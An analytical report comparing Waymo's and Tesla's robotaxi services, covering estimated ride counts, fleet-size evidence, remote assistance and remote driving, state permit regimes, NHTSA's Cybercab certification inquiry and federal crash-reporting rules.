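rides = miles × (1 − empty share) ÷ average trip length

For Waymo in California, this gives 33.3 million × 0.521 ÷ 4.25 = 4.08 million trips, which matches the official count. Tesla's share of miles driven empty and its trip length aren't public, so the example below uses Waymo's.

Tesla's cars had driven nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by the end of September. If they carried a passenger on every mile, and the average trip was 4.25 miles like Waymo's, Tesla had given about 470,000 driverless rides. If the total includes empty miles, and Tesla's cars ran empty as often as Waymo's, it had given about 245,000. Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California that month, so its service there would have matched Tesla's total in five to nine days.

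Trip length matters nearly as much. People can't travel far within a small zone, such as Tesla's first one in Houston, but Austin's service area covers the whole metropolitan area, so trips there can be long. The table shows how the answer changes.

| Average trip | Rides if no miles were empty | Rides if 47.9% of miles were empty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 miles | About 670,000 | About 350,000 |
| 4.25 miles | About 470,000 | About 245,000 |
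| 6 miles | About 330,000 | About 175,000 |

The true number could lie outside even this range. Tesla had few cars spread over large areas for most of the year, so they may have driven farther than Waymo's to reach each customer. If Tesla also did a lot of testing without passengers, the number of rides would be lower still.

The weekly rate is more useful than the total because most of Tesla's miles are recent. Tesla added a little under a million miles in the four weeks after September 3, or about 250,000 a week. On the 4.25-mile assumption, this is 31,000 to 59,000 rides a week. By the estimates above, Waymo was giving 540,000 to 640,000 rides a week nationwide, roughly 10 to 20 times as many.

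Tesla has narrowed the gap since. In the October week that Musk celebrated, Waymo drove seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally. If Waymo's total that week was between its spring figure of 3.9 million and its November figure of 6 million, Tesla drove between about 560,000 and 860,000 miles, two or three times its average for September. The increase in Tesla's ridership depends on how many of those miles were driven without passengers.

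### Waymo's fleet

Waymo does not publish a regular count of its cars, but it must tell federal regulators how many cars each recall covers. According to FutureSearch, Waymo's recall filings covered 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 and 4,488 in November, a rise of 16 percent. These filings are better evidence than press releases because they are formal statements to the government about particular vehicles. However, they count cars with the defect, which can include cars that are being repaired, tested or prepared for service.

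Other counts of Waymo's fleet agree fairly well. Stocktwits' *Alphabet’s Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone* reports that Waymo had recently confirmed a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles, mostly Jaguar I-Pace SUVs, when it passed 200 million miles. Bloomberg's estimates add up to at least 3,800 at the start of September, and ABC News reported more than 4,000 two days later.

Over two-thirds of the Waymo cars in Bloomberg's total were in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, which had more than 500 cars. Austin had more than 300, Atlanta and Miami more than 200 each, and Nashville and Dallas about 100 each. Bloomberg said only that there were "dozens" in San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Waymo's newest cities therefore account for few of its rides.

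Each car averaged about 144 miles a day in the second quarter, when 3,871 cars drove 3.9 million miles a week. In late November, the average was about 190, with 4,488 cars driving 6 million miles a week. Much of the additional driving in California was without passengers, so the higher average is a weaker sign than usual that the fleet was busier.

### Registered, sighted and active Teslas

Tesla's fleet has several counts that differ by a factor of 50 or more, because they measure different things.

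A *registered* car is one whose identification number Tesla has entered with the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, as the state's new rules for automated vehicles require. Registration shows that the car exists and that Tesla wants to use it in Texas. A *sighted* car is one that somebody has ever reported seeing on the road. An *active* car is one seen carrying or seeking passengers within a stated period, such as the past week.

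As of September 22, Tesla had registered 476 cars in Texas, 409 Model Ys and 67 Cybercabs, according to Robotaxi Tracker data reported in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026). Trackers had matched 265 of these to license plates seen on the road, and 179 of those had been seen in the previous 30 days. Only eight had been seen carrying passengers in Austin in the previous seven days.

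| Date (2026) | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| June | 13 to 20 | Active cars without monitors in Austin, an investment site's estimate |
| Early September | Just over 200 | Cars without safety drivers in all cities, from Robotaxi Tracker |
| Early September | Over 100 | Cars seen carrying riders in Austin |
| September 22 | 476 | Cars registered in Texas |
| September 22 | 179 | Registered cars seen in the past 30 days |
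| September 22 | 8 | Cars seen carrying riders in Austin in the past seven days |
| October | Over 300 | Cybercabs, according to Tesla |
| Late November | 1,107 | Cybercabs registered in Texas |
| Late November | 518 | Cybercabs that riders had logged |
| Early December | 1,300 or more | Whole fleet, including cars with drivers, from Robotaxi Tracker |

Lambert concluded that Tesla's launch had increased its fleet only briefly and that the fleet had not grown overall in 15 months, but his count of eight active cars is hard to accept.

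Tesla's mileage that month is hard to reconcile with a count of eight cars in Austin. If eight cars had driven 250,000 miles a week, each would have had to average 186 mph around the clock. Tesla's mileage includes other cities, but even if Austin accounted for only a fifth of it, the eight cars would have had to average 37 mph without ever stopping to charge or pick up riders. If Tesla's cars drove about as far each day as Waymo's do in California, roughly 170 miles, Tesla would have needed about 210 cars to cover the full distance, close to the "just over 200" that ABC News reported from the same tracker.

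The low count could still be right if most of Tesla's miles in September were empty, for instance because new Cybercabs were testing routes without customers. A large fleet could then have been driving while few cars carried riders. In that case, the 250,000 weekly miles would be a poor guide to rides, and the estimate of 31,000 to 59,000 would be too high. Tesla could settle this by publishing its number of trips, as Waymo is required to do in California.

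By late November registrations had risen again, from 67 Cybercabs two months earlier to 1,107. Registrations are a useful sign of future fleet size because Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, said on a call in October that every Cybercab built in Texas so far was joining the company's own fleet. Musk said on the same call that the Austin Cybercab fleet had grown tenfold in about a month, which is consistent with the dozens that started in September and the 300 or more that Tesla claimed in October. By late November riders had logged fewer than half of the registered Cybercabs. Some of the rest may have been in service but unreported, and others were probably waiting in lots.

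### How Robotaxi Tracker counts

Robotaxi Tracker checks license plates reported by riders and passers-by against Texas's registration list to find each car's model and identify registered cars that no one has reported seeing. It counts the cars seen within a chosen period and separately counts those seen with passengers. It also compiles official data, including the CPUC figures that Hubbard used.

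The site counts each car once, so a hundred reports of the same plate add one car to the total.

The tracker undercounts cars by more when fewer riders report their rides. Suppose Tesla has 200 cars in a city, each giving 20 rides a day, or 140 a week. If riders report one ride in 200, the chance that a given car appears at least once in a week is 1 − (199/200)^140, or about 50 percent, so the tracker shows about 100 of the 200 cars as active. If they report only one ride in 3,500, the chance falls to about 4 percent, and the tracker shows about eight.

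Something like this may have happened in Austin in September. Tesla had invited supporters and people with large online followings to its Cybercab launch, and they filled X with videos for several days before going home. The drop from over 100 cars to eight could reflect fewer taxis, fewer people filming them or both, and it's impossible to tell which from the tracker's numbers alone. Lambert himself noted that the ride videos had dried up, so much of the drop probably came from less filming.

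This matters less over longer periods. A car has more than four times as many chances to be seen in 30 days as in a week, which is one reason the 30-day count was 179 on the day the seven-day count was eight. But longer periods also include cars that Tesla has since withdrawn or moved to another city, and an all-time count, such as the 518 Cybercabs, never falls.

The tracker also has gaps that more volunteers in Austin wouldn't fill. Tesla's newer cities may have fewer enthusiasts, and Texas's list doesn't include Florida's cars. People probably report fewer of the cars that work late at night or in outer suburbs.

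Registrations would be the fairest comparison with Waymo's recall filings, since both count cars whether or not they are working that day. The 1,107 Cybercabs registered in late November and the 409 Model Ys registered in September make about 1,500 Teslas in Texas. This is about a third of Waymo's 4,488, leaving out Tesla's cars in Florida and California. In the one week of October that can be compared, Tesla drove a seventh as many miles as Waymo. The dates do not match exactly, but the difference between the two ratios suggests that many of Tesla's registered cars were not yet working full days.

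## Who supervises or helps the cars?

By November 2026, neither company had an employee in the car on public rides, except in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla still put a driver at the wheel. Both companies have office staff who help cars that get stuck. Waymo's staff advise the software and leave the driving to it. Tesla's staff can do the same, but as a last resort they can steer the car themselves at up to 10 mph.

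### What the empty seat changes

Removing the employee from the car is the clearest public step toward driverless service, because any passenger can see whether it has happened. It also removes the only person who can prevent a crash at speed, so the software has to avoid collisions alone. An alert safety driver can brake within a second or two of seeing a hazard. A remote helper has to wait for the pictures to arrive, work out what they show and send back an answer. That takes several seconds, and a car at 30 mph travels 44 feet per second.

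Companies rarely make the change all at once, and people elsewhere may keep some control over a car whose front seats are empty.

| Arrangement | What the person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Employee at the wheel | Steer and brake at any moment | Tesla in the Bay Area |
| Employee in another seat | Stop the car in an emergency | Tesla in Austin from June 2025 |
| Staff in a following car | Reach the car quickly after a problem | Some Tesla rides in Austin, January 2026 |
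| Remote driver | Steer and brake over a data link, slowly | Tesla, after other remedies fail |
| Remote assistant | Answer a question or suggest a path | Waymo and Tesla |
| Nobody at that moment | Nothing | Driverless trips between requests for help, by both companies' accounts |

Several of these can apply to one car, such as a Tesla with empty front seats, a staffed car behind it and an office worker ready to step in. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* pointed out that a ride looks unsupervised from the sidewalk whether or not anyone is supervising it remotely. A monitor may be a precaution who never has to act, or may act every day as part of how the car works, and a passenger may not be able to tell which from a single ride.

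### How Tesla took its employees out of the cars

Tesla's Austin monitors sat in the front passenger seat, while its Bay Area employees sat behind the wheel. Electrek reported that the Bay Area cars had covered more than a million miles by October 2025, and that Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said they still had someone in the driver's seat "due to regulations". Employees in both places had access to a kill switch, according to The Verge (2026).

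Musk had predicted that Tesla would remove the monitors by the end of 2025. Bloomberg Government reported that the company was testing cars with nobody in them that December. On January 22, 2026, Tesla began carrying the public in a few cars without monitors, while the rest of the fleet kept them. Tesla missed Musk's date by about three weeks for the first few cars and by more than seven months for the Austin fleet as a whole.

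Tesla's mix of cars with and without safety monitors changed slowly at first. In the spring, most of its roughly 50 robotaxis still had an employee in the front passenger seat, according to eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*. That April, employees in some Dallas and Houston cars sat in the driver's seat, which was closer supervision than Austin had on its first day. When Tesla expanded in Austin in June, it did not say how many cars no longer had monitors.

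Tesla's labels did not show this mix. Its second-quarter update listed Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa as "ramping unsupervised" and the Bay Area as "safety driver", according to EVwire (2026).

Tesla's wider shift to unsupervised rides in Austin came to light in August. Over two weeks, Robotaxi Tracker logged 170 Tesla rides there in 54 cars, and none had a safety monitor. The site's creator, Ethan McKanna, said cars he had previously marked as supervised were now giving unsupervised rides, The Next Web reported.

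That is good evidence, though it comes from volunteers. If 2 percent of Austin rides had still carried a monitor, a random sample of 170 rides would have had only about a 3 percent chance of including none of them (0.98^170 ≈ 0.03). The sample wasn't random, but the tracker relies mainly on an app that logs its users' rides automatically, so riders had less chance to report only the exciting ones. People posting on Reddit and X described the same change.

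The Next Web cautioned that McKanna had spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team and had just improved the tracker's sources. A week earlier, the tracker had shown only 28 unsupervised Teslas in all six driverless markets, so some of the jump to 54 in Austin alone came from better counting. This affects the estimated fleet size more than the finding that the cars had no monitors, since better sources would not make an employee in the front seat harder to spot.

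| Tesla service | Employee at opening | First public rides without one | No reported staff aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | Passenger seat | January 22, 2026 | By mid-August 2026 |
| Dallas and Houston | Driver's seat in part of the fleet | April 2026 | By November 2026 |
| Miami, Orlando and Tampa | Not reported | July 2026 | By November 2026 |
| Fort Worth and San Antonio | Not reported | Autumn 2026 | By November 2026 |
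| Bay Area | Driver's seat | None | Drivers remain |

The November dates come from Kothari. Tesla may have removed the last employees in Dallas and Houston well before then. McKanna counted roughly 30 driverless Teslas in those two cities during one week of August.

### What share of Tesla's miles is unsupervised

About 15 percent of Tesla's paid miles from the service's launch to July 2026 were unsupervised. That period includes the first seven months, when every car had an employee in it. The recent share is much higher, and Tesla's other figures allow a rough estimate of it.

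By October 2025 Tesla had driven about 1.25 million miles in its two services, all with staff aboard. By July 2026 its supervised total was about 2.1 million, an increase of some 870,000 miles in nine months, or about 22,000 a week. In September its unsupervised total was growing by about 250,000 miles a week. If supervised driving continued at its earlier pace, more than 90 percent of the miles Tesla added in September were unsupervised.

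This share could be too high because Tesla's later unsupervised figures may include empty miles, which the paid miles leave out, and because the Bay Area service may have grown. Even if about half of the unsupervised miles were empty, as in Waymo's California fleet, and the Bay Area's mileage doubled, the unsupervised share would still be about 75 percent. The lifetime share was lower, at most just under half by the end of September, because Tesla had already driven so many supervised miles.

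### Why Tesla moved slowly

Musk gave his main reason on Tesla's second-quarter earnings call (2026). He said most of the 30,000 to 40,000 deaths on American roads each year get no press, but if a robotaxi injured even one person, it would make headlines worldwide and regulators would "immediately clamp down". He wanted to expand as fast as possible without harming anyone. When Tesla still had monitors in all its cars, he had said the company used them because it was "paranoid about safety", not because the technology fell short.

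Other executives gave more practical reasons. Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, said that rules differ from city to city and that Tesla was meeting them one at a time, according to The Standard's *Tesla's once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). Taneja said Tesla wanted to fix problems in a small fleet first.

California's permit rules are enough to explain the drivers in Tesla's Bay Area cars, but not the monitors in Austin. Tesla ran a few cars there without monitors from January while keeping monitors in most of the others, though all of them operated in the same city under the same state laws. Tesla must have thought monitors were still useful in most cars, either because the software sometimes needed them or because the company wasn't ready to manage a whole fleet remotely.

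Taneja's account fits that better than Musk's claim that the monitors weren't making up for any deficiency. Elluswamy said on the July call that the robotaxis were running early builds of the next major software version, V15, with about 40 percent of its planned improvements merged. Removing the monitors slowly was still a reasonable way to manage the risk, because Tesla had driven too few miles to know how often its software would cause a serious injury, and monitors limit the harm while Tesla finds out.

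### How Waymo's remote assistance works

Most of what outsiders know about remote help comes from an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who wants federal standards for it. In February 2026 he sent 14 questions to seven companies that develop self-driving vehicles. Their replies are self-reported, but they include numbers and limits that would be awkward to retract.

According to Waymo's letter to Markey (Ryan McNamara, 2026), the car's software contacts the remote team for help when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently continue. A matching system assigns the request to a free agent with the right certification. The tasks range from checking whether a passenger has left the car clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

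The software keeps driving while it waits for an agent's answer, and it usually resolves the problem before the answer arrives. Agents take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer. The software can use or reject the advice, and the agent becomes available to other cars. McNamara pointed to a video in which an agent suggested a route and the car held back because a cyclist was about to enter that route. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make space and merged back into traffic along a path the agent proposed.

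Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February. About half of the staff worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest worked in two cities in the Philippines. A specialist group in the United States dealt with collisions, police officers and tow trucks.

These numbers make it implausible that agents secretly drive the cars. Waymo (2026) reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles driving over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. If the cars averaged 15 mph, about 1,600 were moving at any moment, or about 23 for each agent. Waymo supplied all of these figures, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of 20 or more for each moving car to have a human driver.

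McNamara wrote that Waymo had never used remote driving, but he disclosed one tool that comes close. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specialist in the United States can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph for a short distance, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of traffic. As of February, staff had used the tool only in training.

Waymo's overseas staff drew the most criticism. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed the Philippine centers at a Senate hearing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's report on the inquiry, objected that messages take longer to reach the Philippines and that agents there need only a local driver's license.

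Messages take about 250 milliseconds each way to the Philippines and 150 within the United States. The extra tenth of a second each way matters little when the agent then spends seconds looking at the scene. The objection about licenses is stronger than the one about delay, because some questions depend on American traffic rules. Waymo says it trains the agents on local rules and retests them every six months.

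### How Tesla's remote help works

Karen Steakley (2026) wrote in Tesla's letter to Markey that either the car's software or the passenger can ask for help. Requests enter a queue, and Tesla's software assigns each one to an operator. Operators, who are all Tesla employees in the United States, cannot connect to cars at will. The main center was in Austin, with a backup in Palo Alto, California. Steakley did not say how many operators Tesla has.

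An operator can talk with the passenger, advise the software or change the car's path. The operator can also send commands, such as unlocking the doors, rebooting a system, setting a new destination or "nudging" the car a short way forward or back at low speed.

If none of that works, the operator can drive the car. Steakley called this a last resort for rare cases, meant to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for an employee or first responder to reach it. The operator can take control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and the software grants access, and can then drive no faster than 10 mph. Elsewhere in the same letter, Steakley wrote that the car must be standing still before the operator takes control.

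The speed limit matters because remote operators see the road with a delay. Markey's office cited research suggesting that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car moves about 4.4 feet in that time, before the operator begins to react to the picture. That is far enough to hit a post or a parked car, but the low speed makes a severe injury less likely. Tesla did not tell Markey how long its delays are.

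| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers help | A request from the software | A request from the software or the passenger |
| Who answers | About 70 agents on duty (February 2026) | Tesla employees, number not given |
| Where | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Austin, with backup in Palo Alto |
| Can staff steer? | No; an emergency tool moves a stopped car at fixed steering angles | Yes, as a last resort |
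| Top speed under remote control | 2 mph with that tool | 10 mph |
| Delay, one way | 150 to 250 milliseconds | Not given |

Steakley wrote in March, before Tesla expanded to other cities and launched the Cybercab. Nobody inside a stuck Cybercab can drive it away, so the remote operators are probably more important to Tesla now.

### How often the cars need help

Markey asked every company how many remote sessions it had per mile or per trip, and how many of them changed what the car did. None would give a figure. McNamara called Waymo's numbers trade secrets. He also argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well the software drives, because the car withdraws most requests before anyone answers.

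California's records show that Waymo had 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard, who describes them as stops where the remote team helps a car. That is about 4 for every 100 rides, or 4.9 for every 1,000 miles.

The count covers all of Waymo's driverless miles in the state, including those with nobody aboard. It appears to leave out requests that the software resolved without help, and perhaps help that arrived while the car was still moving, so it should be smaller than the number of requests. It also does not distinguish a five-second pause from a car that blocked a lane for several minutes.

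The figure of 4 remote assistance stops per 100 rides overstates how often passengers experience one, because it includes stops made with no passenger aboard. If stops are equally common on every mile, an average trip of 4.25 miles has about a 2 percent chance of one, or about one stop in 48 rides.

The number of stops per mile was the same in the second and third quarters. Since Waymo drove 18 percent more miles in the third, the number of stops must have risen by about as much, from roughly 138,000, even though rides fell by 3 percent. Hubbard concludes that the need for help depends on miles driven, so driving without passengers also takes staff time.

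McNamara told Markey that requests do not rise in proportion to miles, because software improvements had "materially reduced" the rate. California's two quarters of data show no such improvement, but the period is short, and during it Waymo returned to freeways and may have been preparing new territory. Requests could also have fallen while stops did not.

At the California rate, the four million miles that Waymo drove each week in February would have produced about 19,600 stops a week, or 117 an hour. Each of the 70 agents would have handled one roughly every 36 minutes. Presumably, agents spent most of their time on other requests, or Waymo kept spare staff for times when many cars need help at once, as they did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

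### Does a car with remote help drive itself?

Markey's office argued that frequent help from remote staff would mean the cars "still rely heavily on human intervention", undermining the companies' claims about autonomy. The companies replied that advising a car is different from driving it. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compared the remote staff for Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. A trucker who calls a dispatcher about a closed road is still the driver. SAE International also distinguishes advice from driving.

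If a car can keep driving or park safely when its connection to remote staff fails, it may need them to finish some trips but doesn't depend on them for safety. Aurora requires that its trucks stay safe when a remote specialist doesn't respond, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo says its cars will find a place to pull over.

Markey's office read this as proof that the cars need their remote staff. The cars do need remote staff to complete some trips, but a car that stops safely by itself when the link fails still meets the Level 4 requirement. The companies' promise that a car will refuse bad advice is more doubtful. According to Markey's report, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

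The software is best able to reject bad advice when its own sensors contradict that advice, as with the cyclist in Waymo's video. It is less able to do so when it has requested help with something it can't assess, such as whether a sign applies, because a wrong answer may look as plausible as a right one. So remote assistance can introduce errors even though the software does all the steering. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, audited Waymo's program in 2025 and confirmed that it followed an industry standard for remote assistance. That supports Waymo's description of its staff's role, but an audit of procedures does not measure how often agents give wrong answers.

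The distinction between advising and driving is harder to apply to Tesla, because its remote operators do both. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) found five federal crash reports in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi, and none among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over.

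Motorhead, a blogger critical of Tesla, accepted that letting operators move the cars doesn't disqualify the cars from Level 4. If the software has already stopped the car safely, the operator is recovering it, like a tow truck driver. It is harder to call the car driverless if it stops somewhere dangerous and needs a person to move it. Steakley's reference to cars in a "compromising position" suggests that this can happen.

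Bonk went further, writing that some rides that looked unsupervised were connected to remote human drivers. The letter and the crash reports support the narrower claim that people sometimes take over stuck cars. They contain no evidence that anyone drives Tesla's robotaxis remotely at ordinary speeds.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether the software or a human operator made a particular decision. In August 2026 an Austin passenger filmed a Tesla creeping forward, backing up, creeping forward again and then driving through a row of plastic posts. The posts had stood there since at least February 2024, according to The Next Web. The software could have done this alone, but the forward and backward movements also resemble the nudges that Tesla's operators can command. It isn't clear from the video which happened, though Tesla's logs could settle it.

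A fair comparison with Waymo would require Tesla's count of remote assistance stops and its total unsupervised miles, including those driven empty. At Waymo's California rate, Tesla would have had about 9,800 stops over the nearly 2 million unsupervised miles it had driven by the end of September. A much higher actual count would suggest that Tesla's software gets stuck more often, provided both companies counted stops the same way and drove in similar places.

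Tesla would also have to report how often its operators took direct control. Five crashes in 100 takeovers would mean that remote driving was hazardous even at low speed, while five in 10,000 would be much less worrying. The number of operators on duty per active car would help show whether Tesla could remove its monitors without replacing them with nearly as many people in an office. Markey had asked how often remote sessions occurred and how many operators there were per car, but Steakley answered neither question in her letter. She wrote that answering some of his questions would expose trade secrets.

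## What must the companies prove and report?

States decide whether a company may carry passengers without a driver. The federal government sets standards for the car and collects crash reports. No authority gives the software a driving test. California comes closest, and it also publishes trip and mileage figures every quarter. Waymo holds every permit it needs there. Tesla runs all its driverless rides in Texas and Florida, which require less proof in advance and publish less afterward.

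### California's permits

Two California agencies regulate robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a self-driving car may use public roads. The CPUC, which also regulates limousines and Uber, decides whether the car may carry passengers and charge them.

The DMV issues three permits. The first lets a company test with a trained employee at the wheel, and requires $5 million in insurance or an equivalent bond. The second lets it test with nobody in the car. For this, the company must also certify that the system is Level 4 or 5, keep a communication link to the car and give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with it. The third, for deployment, lets the company offer the system to the public. To get it, the company must describe the conditions in which the car will drive, submit its test results and certify that it is satisfied the car is safe.

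The CPUC then issues pilot permits for free rides and deployment permits for paid ones. Each comes in versions with and without a driver, and a company must already hold the matching DMV permit.

| Permission | Agency | Waymo | Tesla (early 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | 2014, as Google | Yes |
| Testing without a driver | DMV | 2018 | No application |
| Deployment | DMV | 2021 | No |
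| Free public rides | CPUC | 2019 with a driver, 2022 without | No |
| Paid public rides in a self-driving car | CPUC | 2022 with a driver, 2023 without | No |
| Paid rides in a conventionally driven car | CPUC | Not needed for its driverless rides | March 2025 |

Waymo took nine years to get from its first permit to paid driverless rides. Tesla's Bay Area service uses a charter-party permit, the kind that limousine companies hold. In July 2025 the CPUC explained that the permit allowed Tesla to carry the public only in non-autonomous cars with a human driver. Tesla's drivers can use FSD (Supervised) because California's rules don't count a car with a Level 2 system as autonomous.

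Tesla has no driverless permit. Its software could be good enough for one, but the company lacks the evidence that California would examine. Tesla has held a testing permit for years, but it reported only 12 miles of autonomous testing in the state in 2019 and none from 2020 through 2024.

### Texas and Florida

When Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it needed no state permit for the automated driving. A 2017 Texas law allowed cars to drive themselves if they could obey traffic laws, met federal vehicle standards, carried insurance and had a device to record their operation. It also barred cities from making their own rules for these cars.

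Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 2807 two days before Tesla's launch. Since late May 2026, a company has needed authorization from the Texas DMV to carry people or goods commercially with no human driver. The company must state that its cars meet the 2017 conditions and can reach a safe stop if the software fails, and it must file a plan for emergency crews. The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorization if the cars endanger the public.

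Texas doesn't require a set number of test miles or a period with safety drivers before going driverless. This made little difference to Waymo and Tesla because both were already running cars there without drivers when the requirement took effect. The law gave outsiders access to the state's list of registered cars, which covers both companies but doesn't include their rides, miles or crashes.

Florida requires less. Under a 2019 law, the software counts as the car's operator, so the car needs no licensed person inside. The car must meet federal vehicle standards and be able to stop safely after a failure, and a company running a driverless ride service needs at least $1 million in liability insurance. Companies do not have to apply to the state for approval, and Florida cities, like Texas cities, cannot require their own applications. Tesla could therefore open in Miami, Tampa and Orlando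 in one month without submitting a safety case to the state.

### What a permit certifies

A California deployment permit means that officials have read and accepted the company's evidence, not that they measured the car's crash rate or found it safer than a human driver. The company both supplies the evidence and certifies that the car is safe.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows how little a permit can guarantee. On the same day in August 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to run paid driverless service throughout San Francisco. In October a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, saying in part that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

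The permit still let California act quickly. The DMV could take Cruise's cars off the road without first proving a defect in court, and in November 2026 a DMV order led Waymo to suspend driverless freeway rides. Texas's new law gave it a similar power. Officials can use this power only if they learn of problems, so reporting matters as much as the original approval.

### Who checks the car itself

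The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but it doesn't approve new models before they go on sale. Each carmaker certifies that its own vehicles comply, and NHTSA investigates when they appear not to. Regulators open an audit only when they think a certification might break the rules, according to Condon (2026) in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*.

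Many of the standards assume that a person is driving. This rarely causes Waymo trouble because its cars keep their steering wheels and pedals. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors.

NHTSA opened its inquiry on September 3, 2026, the day the Cybercab began carrying passengers in Austin. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) put the number of vehicles at about 1,000. Tesla had told the agency that the Cybercab met all "applicable" standards, and NHTSA wanted to know how much that claim depended on Tesla deciding that some standards didn't apply.

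A week later NHTSA sent Tesla a special order, a legal demand with 21 requests. Tesla had to answer under oath or face penalties of up to $139 million, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026). NHTSA also reminded Tesla that a company may not certify a car if reasonable care would have revealed that the certificate was materially misleading.

NHTSA's hardest request concerns the brakes. The current standard reads, "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control," but the Cybercab has no brake pedal. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain how the car complies, according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026). The agency also asked for any evidence that the car fails a standard, including tests that Tesla considers invalid.

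NHTSA also asks whether a person can drive the Cybercab with temporarily attached controls, and whether Tesla relied on such controls to certify the car. If it did, Tesla would have to explain why it could remove them before carrying passengers, because federal law prohibits manufacturers from disabling required safety equipment. If it didn't, Tesla would have to explain how a car without a pedal met the brake standard. NHTSA has not accused Tesla of using temporary controls.

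According to Lambert, Tesla will likely argue that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a car that never has one. NHTSA's plans give that argument some support. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported that the agency proposed in June 2026 to drop the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars. But the proposal also suggests that the requirement still applies. In its September announcement, NHTSA listed eight planned changes to the standards and said the existing standards remained in force until it finished.

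Zoox tried Tesla's approach in 2022, when it certified its own car, which had no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA questioned the certification, and after about two years Zoox agreed to seek an exemption instead, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Zoox received the exemption in July 2026. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, thought the Zoox case had made the agency's expectations clear and called Tesla's decision to ignore them "gobsmacking", according to Techdirt's *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026).

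An exemption would limit Tesla to 2,500 cars a year, which helps explain why Tesla didn't ask for one. Tesla registered about 115 Cybercabs a week in Texas between late September and late November, a pace of nearly 6,000 a year.

Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer the special order, and NHTSA moved the deadline from September 30 to October 30. The public version of Tesla's reply contains one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." Rivers (2026) reported this on November 6 in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. NHTSA has the answers and can still reach a decision, but outsiders can't judge Tesla's argument in the meantime.

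A ruling against Tesla could stop or shrink the Cybercab service, and it could also cause trouble in Texas, where a company must state that its cars meet federal standards. The ruling would provide little evidence of how well the software drives, since a car with all the required pedals can still run red lights. Federal standards contain no test of automated driving, though a rule list on the Office of Management and Budget's website includes a plan to develop one. NHTSA would begin by asking the public how to assess these systems.

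### Which crashes the companies must report

Both companies must report crashes under NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, six days before Tesla's robotaxi launch, and runs until April 2028.

A crash counts if the automation was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The rule includes those 30 seconds because software might hand control to a person just before an impact. A crash can count even if the robotaxi touches nothing. When a robotaxi brakes sharply and the driver behind swerves into a cyclist, the company must report the crash if the robotaxi contributed to it or someone alleges that it did.

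NHTSA sets a lower bar for automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) than for driver assistance (Level 2):

| What happened | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
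| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another car hit the automated car | No report | No report |

The deadlines run from the day the company learns of the crash, and the company must report even unverified allegations. A late, incomplete or false report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day. At that rate, a single report filed 60 days late could cost about $1.7 million.

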